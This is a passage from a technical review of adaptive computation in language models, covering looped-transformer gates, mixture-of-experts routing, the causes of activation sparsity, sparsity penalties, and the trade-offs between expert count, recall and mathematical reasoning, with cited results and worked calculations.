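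Fixed weights can also train a network to reach the right answer in fewer loops. The first two loops carry 51 per cent of the weight, so a network that is right only from the third loop onwards incurs the loss on that share. A network that is right after one loop avoids it. Training therefore favours solutions that could stop early, even though it always runs all six loops. Putting more weight on early loops reduced the average number of loops needed for 95 per cent accuracy from 2.19 to 1.38 and raised the highest accuracy reached. But putting 70 per cent of the weight on the first loop made the later ones worse and lowered the highest accuracy.

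Results were closer for Ouro, a family of looped language models from ByteDance that run up to four loops. Popescu and colleagues compared the gates in the 1.4-billion and 2.6-billion-parameter models with the best simple rule on six benchmarks, choosing the settings on separate data. Of the 12 comparisons, the simple rule was more accurate in five and used fewer loops in seven, including three where it did both. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, for example, the smaller model scored 72.9 per cent with 3.13 loops under a simple rule and 72.8 per cent with 3.94 under its gate. The gate was more accurate and used fewer loops in two comparisons. Many of the differences in accuracy were small, and the researchers could pick a different rule for each benchmark, so neither approach has a clear advantage.

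Learned gates did better in a smaller study. In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, Mohammed (2026) trained six-layer models with about five million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. A gate could scale down the contribution of each layer after the first. At equal computation, the learned gates gave a loss of 1.448, compared with 1.459 for stopping when the model was confident. The confidence-based model had been trained with equal weight on every layer's prediction, which was the weaker of the two fixed weightings on MANO.

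Mohammed also reports that the gates skipped 20 per cent of layer operations without any penalty on computation, and presents this as routing learned from prediction alone. However, the gates began training with an average skipping value of about 0.27 on five of the six layers, or 22 per cent of operations, so training without a penalty slightly increased computation. All the layers also ran in full during training, so "skipping" a layer then only reduced its contribution. In separate models, the gates skipped 55 per cent of operations when the task was to copy a list and 22.5 per cent when it was to sort one. This fits the number of steps the tasks need, although the figure for sorting is about where the gates started.

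### Rare words, punctuation and mathematics

In ordinary text, the clearest pattern is that rarer tokens get more experts. Zhao and colleagues found this across 656,000 tokens with their router, ProbMoE. In *LD-MoLE*, Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models by adding eight small experts to each adapted part of the network and letting a learned rule choose how many to use. They found the same pattern among the 200 most common tokens in their data and reported it under the heading "Harder token need more experts".

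Rare tokens might get more experts only because the router scores the experts more evenly for them. In ProbMoE, the number of experts reflects how concentrated the router's probabilities are. The same is true of LD-MoLE, whose rule turns scores into weights by subtracting a threshold and dropping whatever falls below it. At a neutral setting, the rule activates all four experts if their scores are equal, but only one if its score leads the rest by 1 or more. A router has had less training on rare tokens, which could leave its scores for them closer together. The frequent tokens in LD-MoLE also included words from the prompts, which the model reads but doesn't have to predict, so it is hard to separate the effect of frequency from that of a token's role.

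This pattern doesn't seem to require a penalty on computation. ProbMoE has none, and Zhuang and colleagues switched off their optional penalty for their main comparison of methods. In a separate test, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 84.6 per cent without the penalty to 84.0, 83.7 and 83.1 per cent as they strengthened it.

ProbMoE used the fewest experts on school mathematics problems, more on translation and the most on legal questions. If computation followed the number of steps a problem needs, mathematics should get more of it than most text. Zhao and colleagues say the allocation depends on the difficulty of the task, but their scores suggest the opposite. The table compares ProbMoE with a version that always uses the full number of experts.

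| Task | Change in score, OLMoE | Share of experts used | Change in score, Qwen1.5 | Share of experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −1.82 | 80% | −4.29 | 75% |
| Law | −0.04 | 84.5% | +2.70 | 75% |
| Translation | +0.36 | 82% | +3.22 | 75% |

Mathematics was the only task where the flexible version did clearly worse. In OLMoE, it was also the task where the router cut the most experts, and so saved the most computation. The two versions were trained differently too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer experts. Still, it gives no sign that the router kept experts where they were most useful.

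LongCat-Flash also uses more real experts on average for English tokens than for Chinese or mathematical ones, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*. In the sample texts that Meituan examined, the first layer used less computation on numbers, punctuation and function words such as articles and prepositions. Patterns were weaker in the last layer, though in Chinese text the tokens just before punctuation tended to get less computation. Meituan hypothesises that early layers allocate computation by the token's meaning, and later layers by how hard the next token is to predict.

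A model can use little computation on numbers without neglecting arithmetic. Many numbers in a worked solution are copies of earlier ones, and attention, which retrieves them, runs regardless of which experts the router picks. But if a digit gets little computation merely because it is a digit, LongCat-Flash's allocation can't be following the length of the calculation. ProbMoE and the first layer of LongCat-Flash both give numbers little computation, but ProbMoE gives colons and question marks many experts, while the LongCat-Flash layer gives punctuation few.

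### Hard tokens have more loss to lose

Another way to test for a link with difficulty is to measure which tokens benefit most from computation. Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026) did this in *Gated Recurrent Transformers* with a 293-million-parameter looped language model. The model runs the same six loops on every token, but a gate controls how much of each loop's output enters the token's vector. The researchers sorted tokens into ten equal groups by their loss before the first loop. Over the six loops, the loss fell by 0.49 nats in the easiest group and by 5.02 in the hardest.

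Hegazy and colleagues describe this as an implicit routing of computation towards harder inputs, but every token runs the same number of loops, and the gate barely responded to difficulty. Its correlation with a token's loss was between −0.07 and −0.04, where a negative value means that harder tokens take in slightly more of each loop's output. A simpler explanation is that hard tokens have more room to improve. A token with a loss of 0.5 can't improve by more than 0.5, however much computation it gets. Sorting by early loss also selects tokens that the first layers happened to predict badly, and those predictions would tend to improve most under any later computation.

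Which tokens improved more depends on whether the improvement is measured in nats or as a share of the initial loss. The loss fell by 3.39 nats on rare tokens and by 1.92 on single-byte tokens, a group that includes punctuation. But the fall was 42 per cent of the initial loss for rare tokens and 67 per cent for single-byte tokens.

For a penalty on computation, the relevant measure is the improvement in nats, because a loop takes the same amount of computation on every token. A penalty could therefore lead a model to run more loops on rare words than on punctuation, even if neither needs a long calculation. There would be plenty of computation to cut in this model, where the first two of the six loops brought 77 per cent of the total improvement. Running 8, 10 or 12 loops made predictions slightly worse.

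## Why trained dense networks have sparse activations

A dense network runs every neuron on every token, but after training most of its neurons output zero or almost zero. The explanations that researchers have tested for this activation sparsity don't involve saving computation, and on ordinary hardware the sparsity doesn't save any. It could still be mistaken for the effect of a speed prior, because it appears without anyone training the network to be sparse.

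### How a neuron comes to output zero

In a basic feed-forward block, each neuron i has two lists of weights, kᵢ and vᵢ. The block multiplies kᵢ with the token's vector x to get a single number, the pre-activation pᵢ = kᵢ · x. An activation function σ turns this number into the neuron's output, aᵢ = σ(pᵢ). The block then adds up the vᵢ of all its neurons, weighted by their outputs:

y = Σ aᵢvᵢ

A neuron with an output of zero adds nothing to y.

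The activation function decides whether exact zeros occur. ReLU, which ReMoE's router also uses, turns every negative number into zero. Two smoother functions, GELU and SiLU, shrink negative numbers without removing them:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |

Most current language models use a gated block, in which each neuron has a third list of weights, uᵢ, and outputs aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x). SwiGLU is the version in which σ is SiLU. Many of its outputs are small, but almost none are exactly zero.

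Measuring sparsity in a ReLU network only requires counting zeros, but in a SwiGLU network it requires deciding which outputs are negligible. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest outputs until their absolute values add up to a share p of the total, and set the rest to zero. If six neurons have outputs of size 5, 3, 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and p is 0.9, the first three stay and the sparsity is 50 per cent. The researchers lower p until accuracy suffers, and define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps 99 per cent of its original accuracy. Critical sparsity therefore allows a small loss of accuracy, whereas removing a ReLU network's zeros doesn't change its output.

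### From half the neurons to a few per cent

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured activation sparsity throughout the training of T5-Base, a Google language model, with ReLU activations. About half the neurons were active at the start, because random weights give positive and negative pre-activations equally often. By the end, an average of 2.7 per cent were active, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The share ranged from 1.1 per cent in the sparsest layer to 12.0 per cent in the densest.

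Larger models were sparser. In a model with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1 per cent of their neurons active. Widening the layers also lowered the share of neurons that were active, but raised the total number active on each token.

In a trained T5, different tokens use different neurons, so the low average activity doesn't come from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do. Li and colleagues recorded the model's first layer on about 410,000 tokens. A few neurons were active about half the time, and 93.5 per cent were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. But none were dead, and 99 per cent were active on more than one token in a hundred.

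The researchers also used an image classifier to test whether sparsity comes from structure in the data. They trained it once with random labels and once with random pixels in place of the images. In both cases, every layer still ended with less than 10 per cent of its neurons active. In a third experiment, they generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so that the network never saw the same example twice. Some middle layers then had between 10 and 20 per cent of their neurons active, which is denser than usual but far below the initial 50 per cent.

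In the third experiment, the images gave no information about the labels, so the network had nothing to learn, but training still made its activations sparse. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't show that a network has found a way to do its task with less computation.

### Sparsity in newer language models

Recent studies have found comparable figures in models that generate text. *BitSparse* (2026) measured two models that use squared ReLU, which squares the positive values and sets the rest to zero. One was Nemotron-H-8B, which has eight billion parameters. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-nano, a small language model, with several activation functions. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained larger models with gated blocks and ReLU.

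| Model | Activation function | Share of zeros | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 97.3% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-nano, 124 million parameters | ReLU | 89.0% | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million | squared ReLU | 82% | *BitSparse* |
| Gated model, 1.5 billion | ReLU | 84% | Cetin and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H-8B | squared ReLU | 92.7% | *BitSparse* |

The models differ in too many ways for the table to show an effect of size. Szatkowski and colleagues made a better comparison for that purpose, within the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and found that critical sparsity tended to rise with size. They also examined the individual experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that runs 8 of 128 experts on each token. The experts tolerated about as much sparsity as dense networks do, so the model could also do without many neurons in the experts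 it runs.

### A push towards zero at the start of training

The random-data experiments led Li and colleagues to suspect the training process itself. Their explanation starts from the gradient that a neuron receives in the first training step. Suppose that the feed-forward block is the last part of the network, so that its output y is the prediction, and let t be the correct answer. With the squared error ½|y − t|² as the loss, the gradient for an active ReLU neuron is

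∂loss/∂pᵢ = vᵢ · (y − t) = aᵢ|vᵢ|² + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · t

where the sum runs over the other neurons. At the start of training, the vectors v are random and unrelated to one another or to the correct answer. The last two terms therefore average out to zero, while the first is always positive. On average, then, gradient descent lowers the pre-activation of every active neuron. An untrained neuron adds noise to the prediction, and a quieter neuron adds less of it.

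Li and colleagues proved this for the end of the network, for squared error and for the loss that language models use. Shvetsov and colleagues extended the result to every layer and described how the effect reinforces itself. A weight's gradient is the neuron's gradient multiplied by the input to that weight. Inputs that have passed through a ReLU can't be negative, so when the neuron's gradient is positive, training pushes the weights on those inputs below zero. Negative weights lower the pre-activations further, and more neurons output zero.

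If this is right, the drift should appear early in training and on any data, but not in the first layer, whose inputs haven't passed through an activation function. Shvetsov and colleagues observed all of this when they trained a five-layer network on random numbers. The drift should also disappear if the network subtracts the average from its pre-activations. In an image network that does so, only 44 per cent of pre-activations were negative, compared with 60 to 80 per cent in most other networks. The proof strictly applies only to ReLU at the start of training.

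The drift towards negative pre-activations during training also occurs with smooth activation functions. In GPT-nano, 89.3 per cent of pre-activations were negative with GELU and 89.0 per cent with ReLU. But a GELU network has practically no exact zeros that software could skip.

### Flat minima and robustness

Another explanation is that the noise in gradient descent tends to move a network out of sharp minima of the loss and into flat ones, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. An inactive ReLU neuron helps make a minimum flat. If its pre-activation is −2, for example, small changes to its incoming weights or its input leave its output at zero.

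*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposed this link, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turned it into an equation. For an active neuron, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights kᵢ is gᵢx, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the neuron's output. For an inactive neuron it is zero. Squaring the length of each gradient and adding up over the neurons gives a total F:

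F = number of active neurons × average of gᵢ²|x|² over the active neurons

Averaged over the training data, F equals a sum of measures of the loss's curvature, and it is lower when the minimum is flatter. Rearranged, the equation becomes

number of active neurons = F / (average of gᵢ²|x|²)

For example, if F is 6 and each active neuron contributes 0.02, 300 neurons must be active. For transformers, the equation treats each token as if it had its own copy of the weights.

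Peng and colleagues measured both sides of the equation while training image classifiers. F rose during training, which on its own would mean more active neurons, but the average in the denominator rose faster. These measurements can't show that flatness causes sparsity, because the equation holds whatever made the neurons inactive. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed the network in three ways that should lower the ratio. One change added separate trainable vectors to different tokens to strengthen the noise in training. Together the changes improved sparsity by at least 36 per cent in relative terms, on both images and text.

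They also ran a test with artificial activation functions. Each has a plateau where the output doesn't respond to small changes in the input, as ReLU does for negative numbers, but the output on the plateau is 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. Neurons should avoid the plateau if training favours small outputs, and gather there if it favours insensitivity. In most blocks, at least 70 per cent of neurons ended up on the plateau. The networks also included the change that strengthens noise, so the preference for insensitivity may be weaker in ordinary training.

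### Large, noisy steps

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) also explains sparsity mainly through noise. Training estimates each gradient from a small random batch, so every step is partly noise. If the steps are large, the network keeps jumping between the sides of a valley in the loss, and both the loss and the noise stay roughly constant for a while.

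The noise in a weight is proportional to how strongly the network's output depends on that weight, and such noise tends to shrink the dependence. For example, if a number is equally likely to rise or fall by half, its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75 per cent of its original size. The gradient restores the dependence where it helps to fit the data, but elsewhere the noise can wear it down. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output depends on a neuron's weights only for the examples that activate the neuron, so the noise should favour neurons that are active on few examples. A proof exists only for a much simpler kind of linear network, and Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to other networks.

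The conjecture predicts that larger steps, kept up for longer, lead to sparser activations. The researchers tested this on several image datasets with a network of about 100 layers, counting neurons that almost always fire together as a single feature. In the last part of the network, typically 50 to 60 per cent of features were active after training with small steps, compared with 10 to 20 per cent after training with large ones. The sparser networks also made fewer mistakes on new images. On one dataset, their error rate was about 35 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the less sparse networks. This pattern resembles a preference for simpler functions more than a preference for faster computation, although the researchers caution that sparsity may not have caused the improvement.

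These explanations are compatible, because the push at initialisation acts in the first training steps while noise can act for much longer. The amount of computation makes no difference in any of them.

### Ordinary hardware multiplies the zeros too

Sparse activations could hardly make a dense network faster, because a standard matrix multiplication takes as long with zeros as with other numbers. In T5-Base, the second multiplication in a feed-forward block takes 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million, FLOPs per token. Only about 0.13 million of them involve the 83 active neurons, and the other 97 per cent are used to multiply weights by zero.

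During ordinary training, activation sparsity therefore fails the first condition for a speed prior, that runtime must differ. The parameters determine which neurons output zero, but a training step takes the same amount of computation whatever their values. Training with software that skips zeros would meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the prediction loss depends on the network's output, which is the same whether the software skips the zeros or multiplies them.

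So training can't have selected this sparsity for its speed. The experiments support this, because neurons also became inactive with GELU, which produced no zeros to skip, and gathered on plateaus where their outputs were not zero.

### Turning sparsity into speed afterwards

Engineers can use sparsity to speed up a trained network, but they need to know which neurons to skip before computing them. Computing all the pre-activations in a basic block already takes half of its FLOPs. In a gated block, computing the gates takes about a third, and software can then skip the rest for neurons whose gates are near zero. Some systems avoid computing all the pre-activations or gates by training a small predictor to guess which neurons will matter. Others skip small numbers in the input to each multiplication, which needs no predictor. Szatkowski and colleagues put the speedups from such methods at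 roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times.

Savings shrink when a computer processes many tokens together, because it must load the weights of every neuron that at least one token uses. If each token independently uses 5 per cent of the neurons, a batch of 32 tokens uses 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent, of them at least once. According to Shvetsov and colleagues, specialised software can double the speed of text generation, but the gain is greatest when the model handles one text at a time.

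Replacing a smooth activation function with ReLU creates exact zeros in a network that had none. Shvetsov and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in three trained networks, then trained each for one more pass through the data. Between 58 and 74 per cent of activation outputs became zero, and accuracy changed by +0.06, −0.15 and −0.98 percentage points. Accuracy changes little because the early drift has already pushed most pre-activations below zero, where GELU's outputs are tiny.

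Forcing networks to be sparser eventually damages them. Across 79 combinations of network and sparsity s, Shvetsov and colleagues fitted performance, as a share of the best result, with the curve

performance = 0.978 − 0.635 × s^16.72

This gives 0.976 at 70 per cent sparsity, 0.87 at 90 per cent and 0.71 at 95 per cent. Individual networks vary a good deal around the curve. GPT-nano's loss stayed nearly flat up to about 91 per cent sparsity.

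### Which abilities suffer

Average scores can hide large differences between tasks. In *Sirius*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) switched off half the neurons in the feed-forward blocks of trained language models. One method chose the neurons again for each token. The other chose them once, after the model had read the prompt, and saved more computation. The table gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores in per cent.

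| Test | All neurons | Half, chosen for each token | Half, chosen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text (CoQA) | 61.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.5 | 58.7 | 38.6 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 56.0 | 45.7 | 20.7 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 62.3 | 53.0 | 55.6 |

Performance held up on tasks where the prompt contains the answer, but fell sharply on mathematics and code. At about 50 per cent sparsity overall, even the 70-billion-parameter model did worse at school mathematics than the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model.

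Knowledge suffered too, so the results don't divide neatly between stored answers and reasoning, though reasoning may depend on many small contributions while easier tasks need only a few large ones. Errors also accumulate in long answers. If each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, only 61 per cent of 100-token answers will avoid one. Zhou and colleagues found that the sparse models' reasoning was usually sound overall, but a few wrong tokens in the middle ruined the result. Correcting 11 per cent of the tokens restored full accuracy in mathematics.

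Skipping neurons can also lengthen answers. Szatkowski and colleagues found that higher sparsity tended to make the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B write more, so its answers on a knowledge test ran past the length limit. The extra tokens can cancel out the computation saved on each one.

### Training with a charge on activations

In all these cases, the saving comes after training and can't affect what the network learns. Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, instead added a charge during training:

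L = prediction loss + λ × average of |aᵢ|

The L1 penalty applies to the absolute values of the neurons' outputs, averaged over neurons, tokens and layers. It pushes down just as hard on an output of 0.01 as on one of 2, so it drives many outputs all the way to zero. A penalty on squared outputs would penalize small ones very little.

The researchers also wrote software that skips the zero activations during and after training. With this software, the penalty meets all three conditions for a speed prior: computation differs between tokens, the parameters control it, and switching a neuron off lowers the loss. Because λ is fixed, the reward for switching neurons off doesn't stop at a target sparsity, whereas ReMoE's does.

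Like ReMoE's penalty, this penalty measures computation only indirectly, because it depends on the size of an output and not just on whether the output is zero. It also covers only the feed-forward neurons, so it does not discourage computation in attention. And it would push the network in the same direction on hardware that multiplies every zero, where sparse activations save no computation.

The table shows its effect on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, and speed is relative to the ReLU model trained without a penalty.

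| Training | Active neurons per layer | Accuracy | Prediction loss | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no charge | 5,632 | 47.1% | 2.240 | −0.5% |
| ReLU, no charge | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 | baseline |
| ReLU, λ = 0.00002 | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 | +17.9% |
| The same, with dead neurons revived | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 | +19.1% |
| ReLU, λ rising to 0.0003 after a delay | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 | +1.9% |

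A small sparsity penalty cut the number of active neurons by 97 per cent. Test scores hardly changed, though prediction became slightly worse. The model ran only 18 per cent faster because it still computed every gate and all of its attention. The speedup grew with model size, and a model with two billion parameters ran 20.5 per cent faster and trained 21.9 per cent faster.

With λ at 0.00003, speed rose by 25.5 per cent but accuracy fell to 44.8 per cent, although Cetin and colleagues describe performance as essentially unchanged up to that value. At 0.0001, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, but a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred.

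The model with λ = 0.00002 used the fewest neurons on pieces of web addresses and on words such as "couldn", after which the next token is easy to predict. It used the most on words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and on the first tokens of a text, where there is little context.

The looped transformers in the previous section learned to solve their problems before they cut back on loops. Here, the number of active neurons fell to a low level within about the first 1,000 of 30,000 training steps. When the penalty began only after 5,000 steps, the network kept more than three times as many neurons active, even though λ rose to 15 times its usual value. An early penalty therefore seems to affect which solution the network finds, instead of only trimming a finished one. It also made more than 30 per cent of neurons stop responding to any token, which ordinary training didn't do in T5.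 Adding noise to these neurons' weights revived them and left the average number of active neurons at 29.

It isn't clear whether such a penalty favours heuristics over reasoning. The seven tests cover common sense and school science, and none requires a long calculation. With λ at 0.00002, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points on the easier science questions and lost 1.4 on a test that gives the model science facts to apply, and other sizes showed different patterns. The losses in mathematics that Zhou and colleagues found don't answer the question either, because their models had never been trained with half their neurons missing.

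### Fixed limits on active neurons

Other developers limit the number of active neurons instead of penalising them, much as top-k routing limits the number of active experts. *Spark Transformer* (2025) keeps about 8 per cent of feed-forward neurons active from the start of training and chooses them with a predictor that takes little compute. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) impose regular patterns of zeros that NVIDIA chips can skip, such as two zeros in every four weights. They train with these patterns for most of the run and finish with ordinary dense training. This made training as a whole 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, with no loss of quality on their tests.

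Li and colleagues trained image classifiers after replacing 80 per cent of the labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them. An ordinary network reached 25.4 per cent accuracy on new images, and its accuracy was falling by the end of training because it had begun to memorise the wrong labels. A network that could use only 128 neurons per layer at a time kept improving and reached 30.8 per cent. Limiting the active neurons made memorising harder in this experiment, the opposite of what we would expect if less computation always meant more memorising.

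## Whether idle experts buy memory or reasoning

A mixture-of-experts layer also limits how many neurons are active for each token, but it selects them from a much larger pool. With k and the number of layers fixed, adding experts lets the network store more facts without making the computation on each token longer or wider. One might therefore expect sparse models to gain more in recall than in reasoning, even though their training doesn't reward using less computation.

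### A task that more experts can't help with

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this for single-layer transformers. Its example is the length-2 path problem, in which the input lists the edges of a graph and the model must tell whether a start vertex s and a destination vertex d have a neighbour in common.

In a one-layer transformer, the last token gives the answer. The attention block gathers information from the other tokens into one vector, and every later step uses only that vector. Suppose attention has H heads, which are parallel calculations that each produce m numbers. If the input has N tokens and each number has about log N bits, the vector holds about mH log N bits.

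Now imagine that one person knows only the neighbours of s and another knows only the neighbours of d. Attention takes a weighted average, so the first person could work out their own tokens' contribution to it and send this to the second, who could finish the calculation. A model that solved the problem would therefore let two people compare their lists by sending about mH log N bits. But communication theory shows that the number of bits they need grows in proportion to the number of vertices, |V|. The model must therefore satisfy

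mH ≥ c|V| / log N

for some constant c. The number of experts doesn't appear in this formula, because the router and the experts come after attention and can't recover information that the vector has lost.

A dense model with |V| numbers per vector can solve the problem. Each vertex gets its own position in the vector, and attention adds up the edges. Suppose there are four vertices besides s and d, with s joined to vertices 1 and 3 and d joined to vertices 3 and 4. Before averaging, the totals are (1, 0, 2, 1), and the 2 means there is a path from s to d through vertex 3. The feed-forward block only has to check whether any total is above 1.

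Jelassi and colleagues then compare dense and sparse models with the same total number of parameters. The number of parameters in a block grows with the square of the vector length, so if a model has K experts, its vectors can be only 1/√K as long as the dense model's, or an eighth as long with 64 experts. If K is large enough, the vectors are too short for the sparse model to solve a problem that the dense model can solve.

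Under the theorem, a dense model has no such advantage when both models do the same computation per token. The proof allows any function after attention, so adding neurons to a dense feed-forward block wouldn't help either. The theorem also doesn't cover models with many layers, which can compare the lists in stages. Even a single layer could handle 7,168 vertices if its vectors were as long as Kimi K2's, which have 7,168 numbers.

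### Why idle experts are good at storage

Memorising is different. Suppose a model must learn n random inputs, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and a dense model with W parameters of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bW) different functions. To be able to fit every labelling, it needs at least n/b parameters, and it uses all of them on every input.

A sparse model can divide the inputs between its experts. If the router sends about n/K inputs to each of K experts, each expert needs about n/K parameters. The router needs another Km, where m is again the length of a vector. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of active parameters is

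active ≈ n/K + Km

Adding experts shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best choice is K = √(n/m), where both terms equal √(nm). For a million inputs and vectors of 100 numbers, this gives 100 experts and about 20,000 active parameters, compared with about a million in a dense model. The sparse model still stores about a million parameters, so for this task idle parameters are as useful as active ones.

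### Phone books and shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues tested both predictions by training 12-layer models. The sparse models had 8 to 64 experts and ran two at a time. In the memory task, the models learned phone books of between 100,000 and 3 million entries, each pairing a random five-letter name with an eight-digit number. A model's capacity was the largest phone book for which it could reproduce at least 90 per cent of the numbers correctly. This capacity depended on the total number of parameters, including inactive ones. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

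In the reasoning task, models trained on a million examples had to find the shortest path between two vertices in new 50-vertex graphs. Accuracy rose with the width of the model, but adding experts gave only limited improvement.

They then trained 20-layer models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. Sparse models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on factual questions, although far fewer of their parameters were active. The sparse models did worse than these dense models on common sense and mathematics.

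Comparing models of equal total size favours the dense model, which does much more computation on each token. In comparisons at equal perplexity, the sparse models did better on factual questions and about equally well on reasoning. The extra experts therefore improved recall more than reasoning, but these results don't show that they made reasoning worse.

### When lower loss comes with worse mathematics

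Nakamura and colleagues did find such a decline. They trained 16-layer models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and k set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. They tested every combination with vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers, and a smaller selection with vectors of 2,048. All the models trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

With k and the width fixed, adding experts lowered the loss on both training and held-out text. Scores on the trivia test TriviaQA and the common-sense test HellaSwag rose steadily as the loss fell. Scores on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose only up to a point, after which adding experts could lower them even though the training loss continued to fall. Scores on GSM-Plus, which contains variations on the GSM8K questions, followed the same pattern.

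The best sparsity for mathematics depended on the amount of active computation. Among models with few active parameters, sparser ones did better on all four tests. Among models with many active parameters, denser ones did better at mathematics, while sparser ones still did better on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code, the best sparsity for writing programs shifted in the same way.

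At the same training loss, models with a larger k were also better at mathematics. The extra computation seems to be the reason, because changing k made almost no difference when the number of active parameters stayed constant.

Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the idle parameters. With 125 billion tokens, that is a model with about 6 billion parameters. TriviaQA scores kept rising beyond that size.

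Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the pattern. The researchers rewarded the models for solving GSM8K's training problems. In a separate test, they had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but the models with more experts than suited mathematics remained behind.

### Too little data for each expert

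A shortage of computation can't fully explain why mathematics scores fell. Adding experts doesn't reduce the computation each token gets, so if that were the only limit, scores should level off rather than fall. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the experts also had too little training data. If a router sends each of 125 billion tokens to 2 experts and spreads them evenly, each expert trains on about 31 billion tokens when there are 8 experts, but only about 1 billion when there are 256. Learning a method that works on new problems may take many more examples than learning a fact.

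When Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of layers, mathematics scores showed the same rise and fall with the number of tokens per parameter, which fits a shortage of data. But among models with the same number of tokens per parameter, those with a larger k still did better, so computation matters as well. The researchers also suggest that a larger training set could raise the best sparsity, even for reasoning. If so, the decline happens only in sparse models trained on too little data.

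Later work supports the link between idle parameters and data. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and sparse models for the same number of tokens but varied how often the text repeated. The smallest dense models could be trained on the same text eight times with little harm, while comparable sparse models began to degrade at four repetitions and fell behind the dense ones at 32. The damage grew with the total number of parameters, not the active number. Routing became nearly fixed early in training, so each expert kept learning from a small set of tokens that barely changed. Strong regularisation, which randomly blanks out parts of the network during training, kept sparse models ahead of dense ones beyond 64 repetitions.

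This casts some doubt on the programming result, because Nakamura and colleagues' models saw the Python code four times, the point at which repetition began to harm Jha and colleagues' sparse models. The objection is weaker for the mathematics result, because adding experts also lowered those models' loss on held-out text, which wouldn't happen if they were simply memorising the whole training set.

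Training settings may also have contributed to the pattern. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) shows that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changes with sparsity. Nakamura and colleagues used one peak learning rate for the main comparison. They report that the pattern persists when they control for the learning rate, but they varied it only in models with 16 experts and a k of 2, so the sparsest models may not have been trained at their best learning rate. Changing the learning rate or the initial weights produced a similar gap between recall and mathematics without any change in sparsity.

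Other studies confirm that a lower loss is a poor guide to whether sparsity helps reasoning. In more than 2,000 training runs for *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found that loss on held-out text kept falling as the ratio of expert parameters to active ones rose to 128, the highest they tried. But loss also kept falling in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, while the models got worse at mathematics. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) reports a similar difference between loss and test scores in models with zero-computation experts. At equal average computation, a larger share of these experts always lowered the training loss, but test scores peaked when the router made about half of its choices from them.

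### Running more experts at once

If each expert learns a different skill, a problem that combines several skills may need several experts on the same token. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* with SRAVEN, a set of artificial puzzles in which the entries of a three-by-three grid follow hidden rules. They controlled how many of the eight possible rules each puzzle combined, and kept a quarter of the combinations out of training to see whether a model could put familiar rules together in new ways.

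Their models had eight experts per layer. Running only one of them gave the worst results on new combinations at every level of difficulty. Running two worked well on easy puzzles but fell behind on harder ones, and from four rules upwards the best number of experts to run, k, rose roughly in step with the number of rules. Each additional expert also adds computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models needed more specialists or just more neurons. Nakamura and colleagues found that k hardly matters when the number of active parameters is fixed, which favours the second explanation.

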